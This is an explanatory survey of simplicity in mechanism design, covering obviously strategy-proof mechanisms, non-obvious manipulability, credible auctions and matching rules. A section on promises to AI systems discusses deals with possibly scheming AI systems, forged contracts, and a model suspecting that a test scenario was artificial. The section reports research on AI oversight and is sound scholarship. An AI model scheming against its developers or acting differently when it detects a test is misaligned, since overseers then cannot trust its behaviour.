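Boston's old school-choice rule is easy to state but hard to play well, and it fails the worst-case test. Suppose a student's second choice is a popular school where she has top priority. If she ranks it second, it may already be full, and she may end up at her third choice. If she ranks it first, she is certain to get in. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes the rule as one of the simplest imaginable for school choice and attributes the strong incentive to misreport to its simple mechanics.

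Deferred acceptance with schools making the offers passes both tests, although students can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose two schools, North and South, each have one place. Maria prefers North and Tom prefers South, but North gives priority to Tom and South to Maria. Each school makes an offer to its priority student, and both students accept. If Maria had claimed that she would accept only North, South would have offered its place to Tom, he would have given up North, and North would have made Maria an offer.

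Her lie helps her in this case, but if Tom had preferred North, he would have kept his place there and she would have had no school. If she is honest, her worst outcome is South, where she has priority, and her best is North, which she gets if Tom refuses to go there. Her lie therefore improves neither her best case nor her worst. This result does not extend to every kind of matching. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (2026) gives an example in which every stable mechanism allows a lie that improves the best case.

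A lie can also be easy to think of without counting as obvious. In *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, Troyan (2022) proves that a rule is NOM if it assigns places so as to minimise the average position of people's assignments on their own lists. Honesty works out worst when everyone submits the same list, and a lie can work out at least as badly if everyone else submits that same false list.

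But suppose three schools have one place each. Two students both rank them A, B, C, and a third student's first choice is C. One of the first two has to take B, and the average rank is the same whichever of them does. If one of them moves B to the bottom of her list, giving her B now results in a higher average than giving it to the other student, so she is certain to get A. She needs some idea of what the others want, but a student who knows how the rule works could easily think of doing this.

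It is also easy to design an auction that passes the best-case test but gives bidders little reason to bid honestly. In *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2024) design auctions in which each bidder has some chance of a "golden ticket", which lets her win for free. Suppose the winner normally pays her own bid but pays nothing if all her rivals bid zero. The best outcome of an honest bid is now a free win, which no lie can improve on, and the worst is to lose and pay nothing, so the auction passes both tests. Yet a bidder who values the item at $10 still gains nothing by bidding $10 unless all her rivals bid zero, so she has nearly as much reason to bid less as she would without the golden ticket.

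In some settings, NOM rules out few mechanisms. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) proves that, under a mild assumption about preferences, a mechanism is NOM if it never leaves a participant worse off than she started and never leaves two participants who could both gain by swapping.

NOM is more restrictive when one seller trades with one buyer. Troyan and Morrill show that no NOM mechanism can carry out every worthwhile trade, keep participation voluntary and avoid a subsidy. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, trace the difficulty to the best-case test, which requires the mechanism to give the buyer the item for free in his best case while still paying the seller in hers. Even paying the seller a large fixed multiple of what the buyer pays does not solve this. If only the worst-case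 test applies, the mechanism needs no subsidy.

### Between no contingent reasoning and full rationality

Li's agent cannot reason case by case about anyone, while ordinary strategy-proofness assumes that participants can do so about everyone. Ferraioli and Ventre (2022), in *Obvious Strategyproofness, Bounded Rationality and Approximation*, define a scale between the two. At each decision, a participant can reason case by case about k other people. For everyone else, she compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of lying. Write rK for the behaviour of the k people and rT for that of the rest. Honesty passes if

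u(s, rK, rT) ≥ u(s′, rK, r′T) for every rK, rT and r′T.

The k people behave the same way on both sides, while the rest may behave differently. With n participants, k = 0 gives obvious strategy-proofness and k = n − 1 gives ordinary strategy-proofness. The condition is a special case of Zhang and Levin's idea of dividing the possible states into groups. (The similar term "k-step OSP", which *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) uses, concerns how far ahead a participant can plan.)

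A second-price auction passes only at the top of the scale, where a bidder can reason about all of her rivals. Suppose she has nine rivals but can reason about only eight of them, and all eight bid zero. The ninth might bid $50 if she bids her true value of $10, but zero if she bids $11. Bidding truthfully might therefore gain her nothing, while bidding $11 might gain her $10, so truthful bidding fails the test.

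Ferraioli and Ventre study how much better a designer can do as participants become more capable, using two problems. In machine scheduling, the designer divides identical jobs among machines and wants them all finished as early as possible, but only each machine's owner knows its speed. In facility location, the designer chooses a site on a line to minimise people's total distance from it, but only the people themselves know where they are. If everyone is fully rational, a strategy-proof mechanism can achieve the best possible result in both problems.

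With less rational participants, they prove that no mechanism can guarantee a result better than a certain multiple of the best possible finishing time or distance. For scheduling, the multiple is

(√(k² + 4n) − k) / 2.

For facility location, it is (n − k − 1)/(k + 1) if k is less than about half of n. With 100 participants, these formulas give the following limits.

| Others each participant can reason about (k) | Scheduling | Facility location |
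|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 49.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| 33 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 48 | 2.0 | 1.04 |

Ferraioli and Ventre conclude that more rationality improves the guarantee only slightly. The scheduler cannot guarantee a finishing time within twice the optimum unless each participant can reason about at least 48 of the other 99. If real people can reason about only two or three others, she loses little by designing for people who cannot reason about any.

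Their conclusion fits scheduling better than facility location, where reasoning about just one other person halves the limit. There may be no mechanism that reaches the lower limit. For scheduling, however, Ferraioli and Ventre construct a mechanism that comes within a constant factor of the limit when each machine has three possible speeds. All these figures describe worst cases, so typical results could be much better.

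### The evidence for each limit

Obvious strategy-proofness assumes that people cannot reason case by case, and experiments by Esponda and Vespa and by Li give good evidence that many people find this hard. Ferraioli and Ventre assume that people can reason this way about a limited number of others. In support, they cite research showing that even most professional chess players usually think only a few steps ahead. Their scale, however, counts the people someone can reason about rather than the moves she can plan.

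The chess research and the fact that players often miss forced wins are better evidence for Pycia and Troyan's assumption that people have limited foresight. Pycia and Troyan also cite experiments by Bó and Hakimov and by Chakraborty and Kendall, and conclude from them that nearly everyone plays strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as expected. But a mechanism in which people pick once from a menu requires neither foresight nor contingent reasoning, so people's success in it does not show which of these skills they have trouble with elsewhere. Pycia and Troyan propose a more direct measure, the number of steps ahead a subject can plan and still play correctly.

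Strategic simplicity assumes that people struggle with beliefs about beliefs. Börgers and Li support this with everyday experience and an experiment by Alaoui and Penta. Li likewise doubts that inexperienced people could work out how to play the midpoint auction. Strategic simplicity also assumes that people can count on others to avoid dominated strategies, which is less plausible because laboratory subjects often play them.

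NOM assumes that people lie only when the gain is visible in the best or worst case, and some field evidence supports this. *Uneven playing fields in school choice* (2018) describes a study by Dur, Hammond and Morrill of Wake County, North Carolina, where families misreported under the Boston rule. Archbold and colleagues add that bidders shade their bids when winners pay what they bid, and contrast this with auctions of several identical items in which every winner pays the highest losing bid. Bidders in those auctions can also gain by lying, but researchers have found little evidence that they do. This contrast fits the theory, although lies are hard to detect in real auctions.

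NOM makes a wrong prediction in laboratory experiments, where lies are easy to detect. A second-price auction has no profitable lies, so it passes both tests. Someone who lied only when the gain was obvious would bid honestly in one, but many subjects overbid.

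## Participants who cannot check what the designer does

All the standards of simplicity so far assume that the designer runs the mechanism she announced, but bidders often cannot check this. Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction bids $100 and the highest rival bid is $60, so he should pay $60. The seller can invent a bid of $99 and charge him that instead, and he cannot tell because a real rival might have bid $99. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who once charged a trusting regular customer his full bid on every lot, even where the next bid was considerably lower.

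Li had already connected this problem to obvious strategy-proofness in his 2017 paper. He proved (Theorem 2) that a rule has an OSP form exactly when a designer can carry it out even if participants can hold her only to promises they can check.

### Promises a participant can check

Li imagines a planner who talks to each participant in private. At each step she picks one participant, sends him a question with a list of acceptable answers, and receives his reply. She then questions him again, questions someone else, or ends the game by announcing an outcome. Each participant sees only the outcome and his own exchange with her.

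Economists usually assume that the planner can bind herself to a complete plan, which fixes whom she will ask, what she will ask, and which outcome will follow each combination of replies. Li allows her only bilateral commitments. Let O be a set of exchanges and outcomes that a participant might observe, and let φ(p, r) be what he observes when the planner follows plan p and the participants' replies are r. A bilateral commitment to him restricts the planner to plans p for which

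φ(p, r) is in O for every r.

If the designer follows any other plan, some replies would lead the participant to see something outside O, and he would then know that she had broken her promise. For example, a seller who takes sealed bids can promise a bidder in this way that he will either win at a price no higher than his bid or lose and pay nothing. She cannot make this kind of promise about charging the second-highest bid, because he never sees the other bids.

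Bilateral commitments support a rule if three conditions hold. First, the planner has a plan that produces the rule's outcomes when everyone is honest. Second, this plan keeps her promises to all the participants at once. Third, honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others do and whatever the planner does within her promise to him. Without the second condition, she could promise everyone a fixed outcome, so that they had no reason to hide their preferences, then ask for those preferences and use the answers however she liked.

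Li proves that bilateral commitments can support a rule exactly when an OSP mechanism can implement it. The proof relies on his first theorem, because a bilateral commitment puts a participant in the position of the agent who cannot reason case by case. The participant knows which outcomes may follow each exchange with the planner, but the planner may be running any game that looks the same to him. Honesty therefore has to be dominant in all of these games, which by the first theorem means it has to be obviously dominant.

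So it makes no difference whether a participant fails to understand how the others' moves affect his outcome, or understands the announced rules but cannot hold the planner to them. When a seller announces a second-price auction, a bidder may mistake it for a third-price auction or worry that the seller is secretly running one. Either way, he can be sure that honest bidding is best only if it would be best in both formats.

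### What a clock changes

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values an item at $100 and suspects that the seller will invent a bid $1 below his own. If the highest real rival bid is $60, he expects to gain $1 by bidding $100 and $31 by bidding $70. Bidding his true value is no longer his best choice, even though the seller has kept every promise the bidder could check.

In a clock auction, the seller can cheat by pretending that someone else is still bidding. Suppose a bidder values the item at $100, the last real rival quits at $60, and the seller keeps the clock running to $80. The bidder now pays $80 and gains $20 instead of $40. Honest bidding is still his best choice, even if the seller invented every rival, because quitting earlier would have left him with nothing.

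The bidder in a clock auction thus has no reason to regret being honest, but the seller can still make him pay too much. Cheating is riskier for her than in a sealed-bid auction, however. If he submits a sealed bid of $100, she knows exactly how far she can push the price. During a clock auction, she knows only that he has not quit yet, and if she goes past $100, he leaves and she keeps the item.

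The same is true when people pick items in turn. An administrator can promise each participant whatever he picks from the items she shows him. If the order is supposed to be random, she can let a friend choose first, because in Li's model participants do not observe when she contacts the others. Everyone should still pick his favourite of the items he is shown, but the friend gets an unfair advantage.

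Li's theorem therefore identifies rules that a planner can carry out by making promises participants can check, but it does not guarantee that she will follow those rules. Akbarpour and Li point out that the 2017 paper did not model the auctioneer's incentives.

### When the seller prefers to follow the rules

Akbarpour and Li model these incentives with a similar game, in which the auctioneer contacts bidders one at a time by telephone. She may depart from the announced rules only in ways that are safe. A deviation is safe if, whatever the bidders' values, everything that each of them sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that he might have seen the same thing under the rules if the others' values had been different. A mechanism is credible if

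average payoff from following the rules ≥ average payoff from any safe deviation.

Charging $99 to a bidder who offered $100 is a safe deviation that raises the seller's revenue, so the second-price auction is not credible. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is credible. The seller can only charge a bidder what he bid, and the rules already give her the highest bid.

The clock auction is credible if it opens at the right price. Suppose the seller thinks that each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. All but one of the bidders have quit, and the price is $60. She can sell now for $60, or invent a rival bidder and push the price to $70. The remaining bidder will stay with probability 3/4, so the false bid would bring her only $52.50 on average. If the price is $20, however, pushing it to $50 succeeds with probability 5/8 and brings her $31.25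 on average. False bids raise her expected revenue only when the price is below $50. Since $50 is also the opening price that would earn her the most, she has no reason to cheat if she starts the clock there.

In the general proof, honest bidding is a best response to every safe deviation by the seller because it is obviously dominant in the clock auction. If a safe deviation raised more money on average, the seller could have announced it as the rules, and bidders would have behaved the same way. That would contradict the assumption that the original auction raised the most.

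Akbarpour and Li conclude that a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: bidders submit sealed bids once, the auction is strategy-proof, and it is credible.

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending clock with the best opening price | No | Yes | Yes |

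These results assume that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution. If the seller expects one bidder to value the item more than the others do, she may gain by secretly setting a higher minimum price for him.

The seller may also know more than the bidders have told her. In *Shill-Proof Auctions*, Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) study shill bids, which a seller submits under another name. A seller who knew every bidder's value would use shill bids to push the price in an ascending auction to just below the highest value. She could not do this in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone claims the item, because her shill bid would end the sale and leave her with the item. Komo and colleagues prove that, among revenue-maximising auctions in which everyone sees all the bids, only the Dutch auction protects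 bidders from a seller who knows their values. But it is not strategy-proof, since a bidder has to guess how long he can wait before someone else claims the item.

Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows what the item costs her, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible. The Dutch auction may not be credible either, but an ascending auction can still be.

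Some evidence suggests that people respond to a seller's freedom to cheat. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, had a laboratory subject act as the seller and keep the revenue. When sellers could break the second-price rule, they often overcharged the winner. In this version, a large majority of bids fell between what theory predicts for a first-price auction and for a second-price auction with an honest seller, so most bidders bid less than the item was worth to them. Bidding low is a sensible precaution against being overcharged, and teaching bidders why truthful bidding is dominant under the official rules would not remove that risk.

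### Auctions run by a broker's software

A bidder in an online auction may not know whether the other bidders are real or are shills bidding on the seller's behalf. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) cites an estimate that about 9% of bidders in a sample of eBay Motors auctions were shills and that 22% of listings contained shill bids. If everyone knew the number of real buyers, an extra bidder would expose the seller, but bidders can't check this on websites where anyone can join under any name. eBay forbids shill bidding and says it monitors bidding patterns to catch offenders.

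The broker may also be the one who cheats. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 trade report about exchanges that use software to auction advertising space. Some exchanges raised the minimum price after the bids came in, which has the same effect as inventing a second-highest bid. The practice persisted because neither the website selling the space nor the advertiser had all the data. They would have had to compare records to find out which of them the broker was cheating.

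Vickrey suggested having a third party with no stake in the result run the auction. But eBay, Christie's and Sotheby's all charge commissions that rise with the sale price, partly because it is hard to motivate a broker who gains nothing from a good sale. An advertising exchange cannot always switch to a clock auction, because some of these auctions have to finish within milliseconds. If each bidder submits a single sealed bid, the exchange must choose between a strategy-proof rule and a credible one.

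Advertisers bid so often that they can look for suspicious patterns in the prices they pay, which someone who buys a single painting cannot do. Sharing information also helps, but a second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders tell each other what they bid. If even one keeps his bids private, the auctioneer can attribute a false bid to him.

Cryptography offers another solution. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) analyses auctions in which bidders post encrypted bids on a public ledger, each with a deposit. A seller who enters false bids and later hides the inconvenient ones loses the deposits. The public ledger matters because a seller who communicates with each bidder privately can show different bidders contradictory sets of bids. Bidders still have to believe that the system works as described, and Akbarpour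 and Li note that persuading them can be costly.

### Promises to AI systems

AI developers control far more of what their systems observe than auctioneers control of what bidders observe. This has become a practical problem for researchers who want to make deals with AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a deal in which the system works safely and usefully for a fixed term, and people pay it later if it has complied. The system would have to believe that it will be paid.

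*Strategy-stealing argument against AI dealmaking*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, argues that it would not. In the post's example, a company promises to give an AI system shares in ten years if a panel of judges approves the system's conduct. Someone at the company proposes showing the system forged contracts instead. If the system cannot tell the difference, it will behave the same way and the company will keep the shares, so a rational company would choose the forgery. A sophisticated system can follow this reasoning too, so it will ignore all such offers, real or forged.

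The post does not mention Li's theorem, so any link between them is an inference. In Li's terms, a developer who can forge everything the system sees cannot make a bilateral commitment to pay the system in the outside world, because the system could never detect a breach. In Akbarpour and Li's terms, the forgery is a safe deviation that saves the developer money, so the deal is not credible. The comparison also suggests a partial solution, which is to offer a reward the system observes directly, such as a task it prefers, because the developer cannot fake it. But it is unclear whether AI systems want such rewards.

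Commenters on the post mostly dispute the assumption that a perfect forgery is possible and easy. A system might ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a conversation with an outsider whose style it knows. One commenter cites a test in which an oddly placed "the" in an instruction about emails made Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspect that the scenario was artificial. Others argue that a record of kept promises has value because future systems may learn how developers treated earlier ones. This argument is weaker for rare, very high-stakes deals, where a developer has the most to gain from cheating and may not need its reputation afterwards.

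An offer can also still have value to a participant who doubts it will be honored. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests offering more generous terms to make up for the risk. A system that thinks a promise has a one-in-four chance of being kept, and cares only about its average payoff, would want four times as much as it would if it were certain of being paid. But a larger promised payment also gives the developer a stronger temptation not to pay.

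Several researchers have proposed ways for developers to make themselves easier for AI systems to believe. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that developers use a particular string of text only to mark true statements, avoid faking offers of deals in experiments, and compensate systems that suffer from being deceived. He considered using a cryptographic signature instead of the string, but knew of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds logs of each use of the string and quarterly public reports. The draft acknowledges that a model might suspect the evidence for the policy is fake, but suggests that advanced models may be able to recognise real discussions of it on the internet.

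Some developers and researchers have begun to build a record of keeping promises to AI models. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some cases offered it up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. The offer of money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objections to Fish did, so the experiment is better evidence that people can keep such promises than that payment motivates a model.

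## Which rules can be made obviously strategy-proof, and what is lost

Many rules have no obviously strategy-proof form, so a designer who insists on obvious strategy-proofness may have to accept a worse allocation. The theory is most complete for problems in which each participant ends up in one of two positions, such as winning an item or going without it.

### A clock for each participant

In what Li calls a binary allocation problem, each participant is either in the allocation or out of it, and otherwise cares only about the money she pays or receives. Examples are an auction in which every buyer wants one item, a purchase from suppliers who can each do one job, and a bridge that a town builds for everyone or for no one. An allocation rule for such a problem has a strategy-proof form exactly when raising a participant's value never removes her from the allocation, with the others' values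 held fixed. Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is more restrictive. Li proves that every OSP mechanism for such a problem is in essence a personal-clock auction, after removing the points that honest play never reaches. Conversely, every personal-clock auction is an OSP form of some rule.

In a personal-clock auction, a participant who has a real choice faces two options. One comes with a fixed payment, often zero. The terms of the other can get worse for her but never improve. Each time they get worse, she can quit and take the fixed option for good. If she never quits, she gets the other option on the latest terms, unless the designer removes her and gives her the fixed option. The clocks are personal because the terms can differ between participants and can depend on what the others have done.

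Suppose a buyer values an item at $10, and her price starts at $4 and may jump to $7 while a rival's rises only from $3 to $5. She should still stay, just as she would in an ordinary clock auction. The seller may tell her at any point that she is out, but that leaves her no worse off than quitting would.

In a seller's clock, the price falls instead of rising. Suppose the owner of a painting values it at $6, and a museum offers her $15, then $11, then $8. If she quits, she keeps the painting and receives no money. At $8 she should stay, because she will either sell for more than $6 or keep the painting, which is all she gets by quitting. When the offer drops to $5, she should quit. The 2017 auction in which the US government bought back television stations' broadcast rights used seller's clocks on a large scale. Each station had its own offer, which fell until the software could no longer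 find a channel on which the station could stay on air.

The terms can move in only one direction because a participant who might get a better deal by waiting has to guess. Suppose a buyer values an item at $10 and its price could fall from $7 to $2. Accepting at $7 would gain her $3, while waiting might gain her $8, or nothing if someone else took the item first. Neither choice is obviously dominant. This restriction excludes the Dutch auction but allows markets in which some people face buyers' clocks and others sellers' clocks. Li suggests that the theorem helps explain why ascending auctions are so common.

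### Swapping goods without money

Li's other main application involves no payments. Several people each own a house and would consider swapping. Under the top trading cycles rule, everyone points to the owner of the house she likes best, who may be herself. Because there are finitely many people, following the pointers from person to person must eventually lead to a cycle. Everyone in a cycle receives the house of the person she pointed to and leaves. The others point again among the remaining houses until nobody is left. The rule is strategy-proof, and no group of owners could all do better by trading only among themselves.

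With two owners, an OSP version is easy to find. The designer asks the first owner whether she wants to swap. If she says no, she keeps her house. If she says yes, she either gets the house she prefers or keeps her own, so agreeing can't hurt her.

Li proves that the rule has no OSP version when there are three or more owners. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own houses A, B and C, and each is known to like both of the other houses better than their own. Each then has two possible rankings. If the rule had an OSP version in general, pruning would give it one for this smaller problem too.

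The outcome depends on what Ana, Ben and Cleo want, so one of them must be the first to face a real choice. Suppose it is Ana, and she prefers B to C. If she acts honestly, she may end up keeping A, her last choice, because Ben and Cleo want each other's houses and swap. If she acts as if she prefers C, she may get C, because Cleo wants A. The best case of lying is better than the worst case of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant for her. The same argument applies to Ben and Cleo, so none of them can be the first to reveal anything.

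### When deferred acceptance has an OSP form

Deferred acceptance also cannot be made obviously strategy-proof if the schools' priorities conflict enough. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) proved this in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, using an example with three students and three schools that have one place each.

| School | First priority | Second priority | Third priority |
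|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Y | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| Z | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

In their proof, they again allow each student two possible rankings and look for a student who could act first. Suppose Ana acts first, and she prefers Y to X and X to Z. If she is honest, Ben may apply to Z and Cleo to Y. School Y prefers Cleo to Ana, so Ana ends up at X.

Now suppose Ana acts as though her order were Z, Y, X. Ben and Cleo may both apply to X, with Z as their second choice. In that case X keeps Ben, Cleo moves on to Z and displaces Ana, and Ana moves on to Y, her true favourite. So Ana can get her first choice by lying, while honesty can leave her with her second. The table is symmetric across the three students, so Ben and Cleo cannot go first either.

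A larger market has no OSP version if it contains any three students and three schools with this pattern. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that a large market almost certainly contains such a group if priorities are drawn at random. Choosing another stable rule does not help, because only the student-proposing version is even strategy-proof for students.

Obvious strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when schools' priorities are acyclic. A cycle consists of three students and two schools, where one school ranks the students in the order a, b, c and the other ranks c above a. If there are no cycles, the students fall into successive groups of one or two, and every school ranks everyone in an earlier group above everyone in a later one, so schools can disagree only about the order within a pair. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) uses an example with four students, here called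 Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and four schools with one place each.

| School | Priority order |
|---|---|
| W | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan |
| X | Ben, Ana, Cleo, Dan |
| Y | Ana, Ben, Dan, Cleo |
| Z | Ben, Ana, Dan, Cleo |

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's procedure for such priorities consists mostly of yes/no questions. The administrator begins with Ana and Ben. Ana has top priority at W and Y, so he asks her whether W is her favourite of all the schools, and then whether Y is. If she says yes to either, she gets that school and leaves. If she says no to both, he asks Ben the same about X and Z, where Ben has top priority. If Ben also says no twice, Ana's favourite must be X or Z and Ben's must be W or Y. They want different schools, so both get their favourites.

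If one of them leaves early, the other has top priority at every remaining school and picks one. Cleo and Dan then divide the last two schools the same way.

Suppose Ana's order is X, W, Y, Z, and Ben also likes X best. Ana says no to W and Y. Ben says yes to X and gets it, and Ana then picks W. Schools Y and Z both rank Dan above Cleo, so Dan picks next and Cleo takes the last school. Deferred acceptance with lists gives the same result, since Ana and Ben would both apply to X, and X would keep Ben and reject Ana, who would then get W.

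Ana can see that honesty is safe. If she says no to W, she risks losing X to Ben, but Ben can claim only X or Z before she chooses again, so W will still be available to her. The worst she can get after an honest no is at least as good as W, which is all a false yes would get her. If W is her favourite, saying yes secures it. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski contrast this with a clock auction, where a bidder's prospects get worse as she waits, whereas a student who waits here may be able to claim more schools than before.

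Zhu and colleagues know of no earlier experiment that tested an OSP version of deferred acceptance. The experiments with step-by-step applications in Valencia and elsewhere used versions that are not OSP, so they provide little evidence of how well people would do with these yes/no questions.

Besides acyclic priorities, few allow an OSP version of deferred acceptance. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (Thomas, 2020) identifies these exceptions as those in which, among the students involved in a cycle, all but two schools have the same priority list and those two differ by swapping neighbours in a fixed pattern. In every OSP version, each student acts at most twice, because the mechanism can rarely guarantee her a place at a school where others rank above her and so cannot keep asking her questions without putting something at risk.

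These conditions are hard to meet in practice. When each school has one place, an OSP version can exist only if at most two different students hold first priority across all the schools. It is therefore impossible if three schools each give first priority to a different child from their own neighbourhood. Thomas set out to find useful new cases and concluded that practical matching needs a different definition of simplicity.

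### Votes and houses

Even a majority vote between two options is not obviously strategy-proof. Suppose three people vote in turn and the first prefers option A. The other two may both vote for B after she votes for A, or both vote for A after she votes for B. A rule that lets any one person veto B is obviously strategy-proof. Someone who wants A can veto B and get A for certain, and someone who wants B loses nothing by not vetoing it.

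Bade and Gonczarowski found the same pattern when the options lie on a line, such as tax rates, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Choosing the median of the voters' ideal rates is strategy-proof but has no OSP form. Choosing the lowest ideal rate does have one, in which an official announces a low rate and keeps raising it until somebody says stop. A voter whose ideal is 20% has no reason to say stop at 10%, because every rate from 10% to 20% is at least as good for her as 10%. Bade and Gonczarowski show that the OSP rules which respect unanimous wishes are all, in effect, dictatorships with safeguards, where one person chooses and others can stop her from going too far towards either extreme.

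They also studied how to allocate houses that nobody owns yet. The efficient OSP rules resemble serial dictatorship with some bartering. At most two people trade at a time, while others may wait for one particular house after turning down every other one they could have had. Pycia and Troyan cover a wider range of problems without money, and find that OSP games there have the same take-or-pass form as the game with 100 objects. They also prove that serial dictatorship in random order is the only mechanism that is OSP, efficient and symmetric between participants. This may be why it is popular, but people who have never heard of obvious dominance also like it, and they may just find it fair and easy to run.

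### How far from the best allocation

A rule with no OSP form may still have a close substitute. Computer scientists measure closeness with an approximation ratio. A mechanism has a ratio of α if, whatever the participants' values,

total value under the best allocation ≤ α × total value under the mechanism.

A ratio of 1 means that the mechanism always finds the best allocation. A ratio of 2 means that it always achieves at least half of the best total, and it usually does better, since the ratio describes the worst case.

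When several different items are auctioned to bidders with additive values, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a generalisation of the second-price auction, is strategy-proof and achieves the best total value (a ratio of 1). Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, showed that with m items and n bidders, no OSP mechanism without randomness has a ratio better than min{m, n}, provided that honest bidders never lose by taking part and the seller never pays them. With 10 items and 20 bidders, such a mechanism cannot guarantee more than a tenth of the best total. The same bound holds if each bidder wants only one item.

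The seller could run a separate clock auction for each item, but the auctions together would not be OSP, even though each would be on its own. Suppose a bidder values a painting and a vase at $10 each, and the price of the painting has reached $6. If she quits the painting auction, she may still win the vase for nothing and gain $10, whereas if she stays, she may win neither item. The best case of quitting is better than the worst case of staying, so the combined auctions fail the test, even though her decision about the painting need not affect what happens with the vase. A real bidder would probably see that the two decisions are separate. Part of the loss that Ron measures therefore comes from how strict the obviousness test is, and that part might not be necessary for people who can reason about one auction at a time.

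A very crude mechanism, selling all the items as a single lot in one clock auction, reaches Ron's bound. Under the best allocation, at most min{m, n} bidders receive items, and each values her share no more than the winner of the lot values the whole. The best total value is therefore at most min{m, n} times the winner's value for the lot. If ten bidders each want a different item and nothing else, it can be close to ten times the winner's value.

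Ron proves that no OSP mechanism does better by again considering which bidder could act first. The proof is easiest to follow with two bidders, two identical items and three possible types for each bidder. A small type would pay $1 for an item and a medium type $5, and neither has any use for a second. A large type would pay $16 for the pair and nothing for a single item. A mechanism with a ratio better than 2 must do the following.

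| Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Result for bidder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Wins an item and pays at most $1 |
| Medium | Large | Wins nothing and pays nothing |
| Large | Small | Wins both items and pays at most $4 |

If bidder 1 is the medium type and acts honestly, she may therefore gain nothing. If she imitates the small type, she may get an item for $1 and gain $4, so honesty can be obviously dominant only if the medium and small types act the same way at this point. If she imitates the large type, she may get both items for $4 and gain $1, so the medium and large types must also act the same way. Since all three types act the same way, bidder 1 reveals nothing about her type. The same is true of bidder 2. But the right allocation depends on their types, so no such mechanism exists. Ron's proof for additive values uses the same argument with different types.

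The bound depends on how varied the bidders' values can be. Ron gives an OSP mechanism that always finds the best allocation when every item is worth nothing, a low amount or a high amount to each bidder, and the two amounts are the same for everyone. Every item costs the low amount. The bidders take turns buying the items they value highly, then take turns again with whatever is left. Only the first-round purchases bring a profit, so nobody has a reason to delay them or to buy anything else early.

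### Jobs, routes and greedy algorithms

In machine scheduling, where only the owners know how fast their machines are, what an OSP mechanism can achieve also depends on the range of types. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2018) shows that an OSP mechanism can match the best schedule if each machine has only two possible speeds. With three possible speeds and n machines, the best approximation ratio an OSP mechanism can achieve is about √n, which gives the figure of 10 for 100 machines in the scale of rationality.

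The designer achieves this ratio by first running a descending auction that picks out the √n slowest machines (rounded up), and then an ascending auction that finds the fastest. An auction that only ascends or only descends has a ratio of n. The problem is not binary, because a machine can receive any number of jobs and is not simply in or out. Personal clocks therefore don't cover every obviously strategy-proof mechanism outside binary problems.

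Ferraioli and colleagues also studied a buyer who wants the cheapest route between two towns. Each route has two links, and the owner of each link has a private cost of $1 or $3. Consider the first owner to reveal her cost. If she says $1, the other link on her route may cost $3 while both links on the rival route cost $1, so the buyer passes her over. If she says $3, her partner may cost $1 while both rival links cost $3, so the buyer chooses her. Let Q be what she receives in the first case and P what she receives in the second. Honesty is obviously dominant for both possible costs only if

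Q ≥ P − 1 and P − 3 ≥ Q.

Together these require P − 3 ≥ P − 1, which is impossible whatever the payments. Ordinary strategy-proofness avoids the contradiction because it holds the other owners' costs fixed, in which case the buyer is never less likely to choose an owner whose cost is lower. If one of the routes is a single direct link, an OSP mechanism can always find the cheaper route.

Constraints like this one lead designers towards greedy algorithms, which build a solution through small decisions that they never revise. A forward greedy algorithm repeatedly accepts the most promising candidate, while a reverse greedy algorithm starts with everyone and repeatedly rejects the least promising. A clock auction is reverse greedy because each price change can permanently remove a bidder. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* shows that OSP mechanisms have to use certain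 greedy algorithms whenever a single number describes each participant's type. It also finds that reverse greedy mechanisms are more robust than forward ones when participants can plan only some of their own future moves.

A greedy algorithm can miss the best solution. Suppose a hall can host either one large event or two small ones, and is worth $10 to the organiser of the large event and $6 to the organiser of each small one. If the owner keeps dropping the lowest bidder until the rest fit, she drops both small events, and the total value is $10 instead of $12. She could give the small bidders slower clocks, but in other cases this would let a single small event worth $6 displace a large one worth $10.

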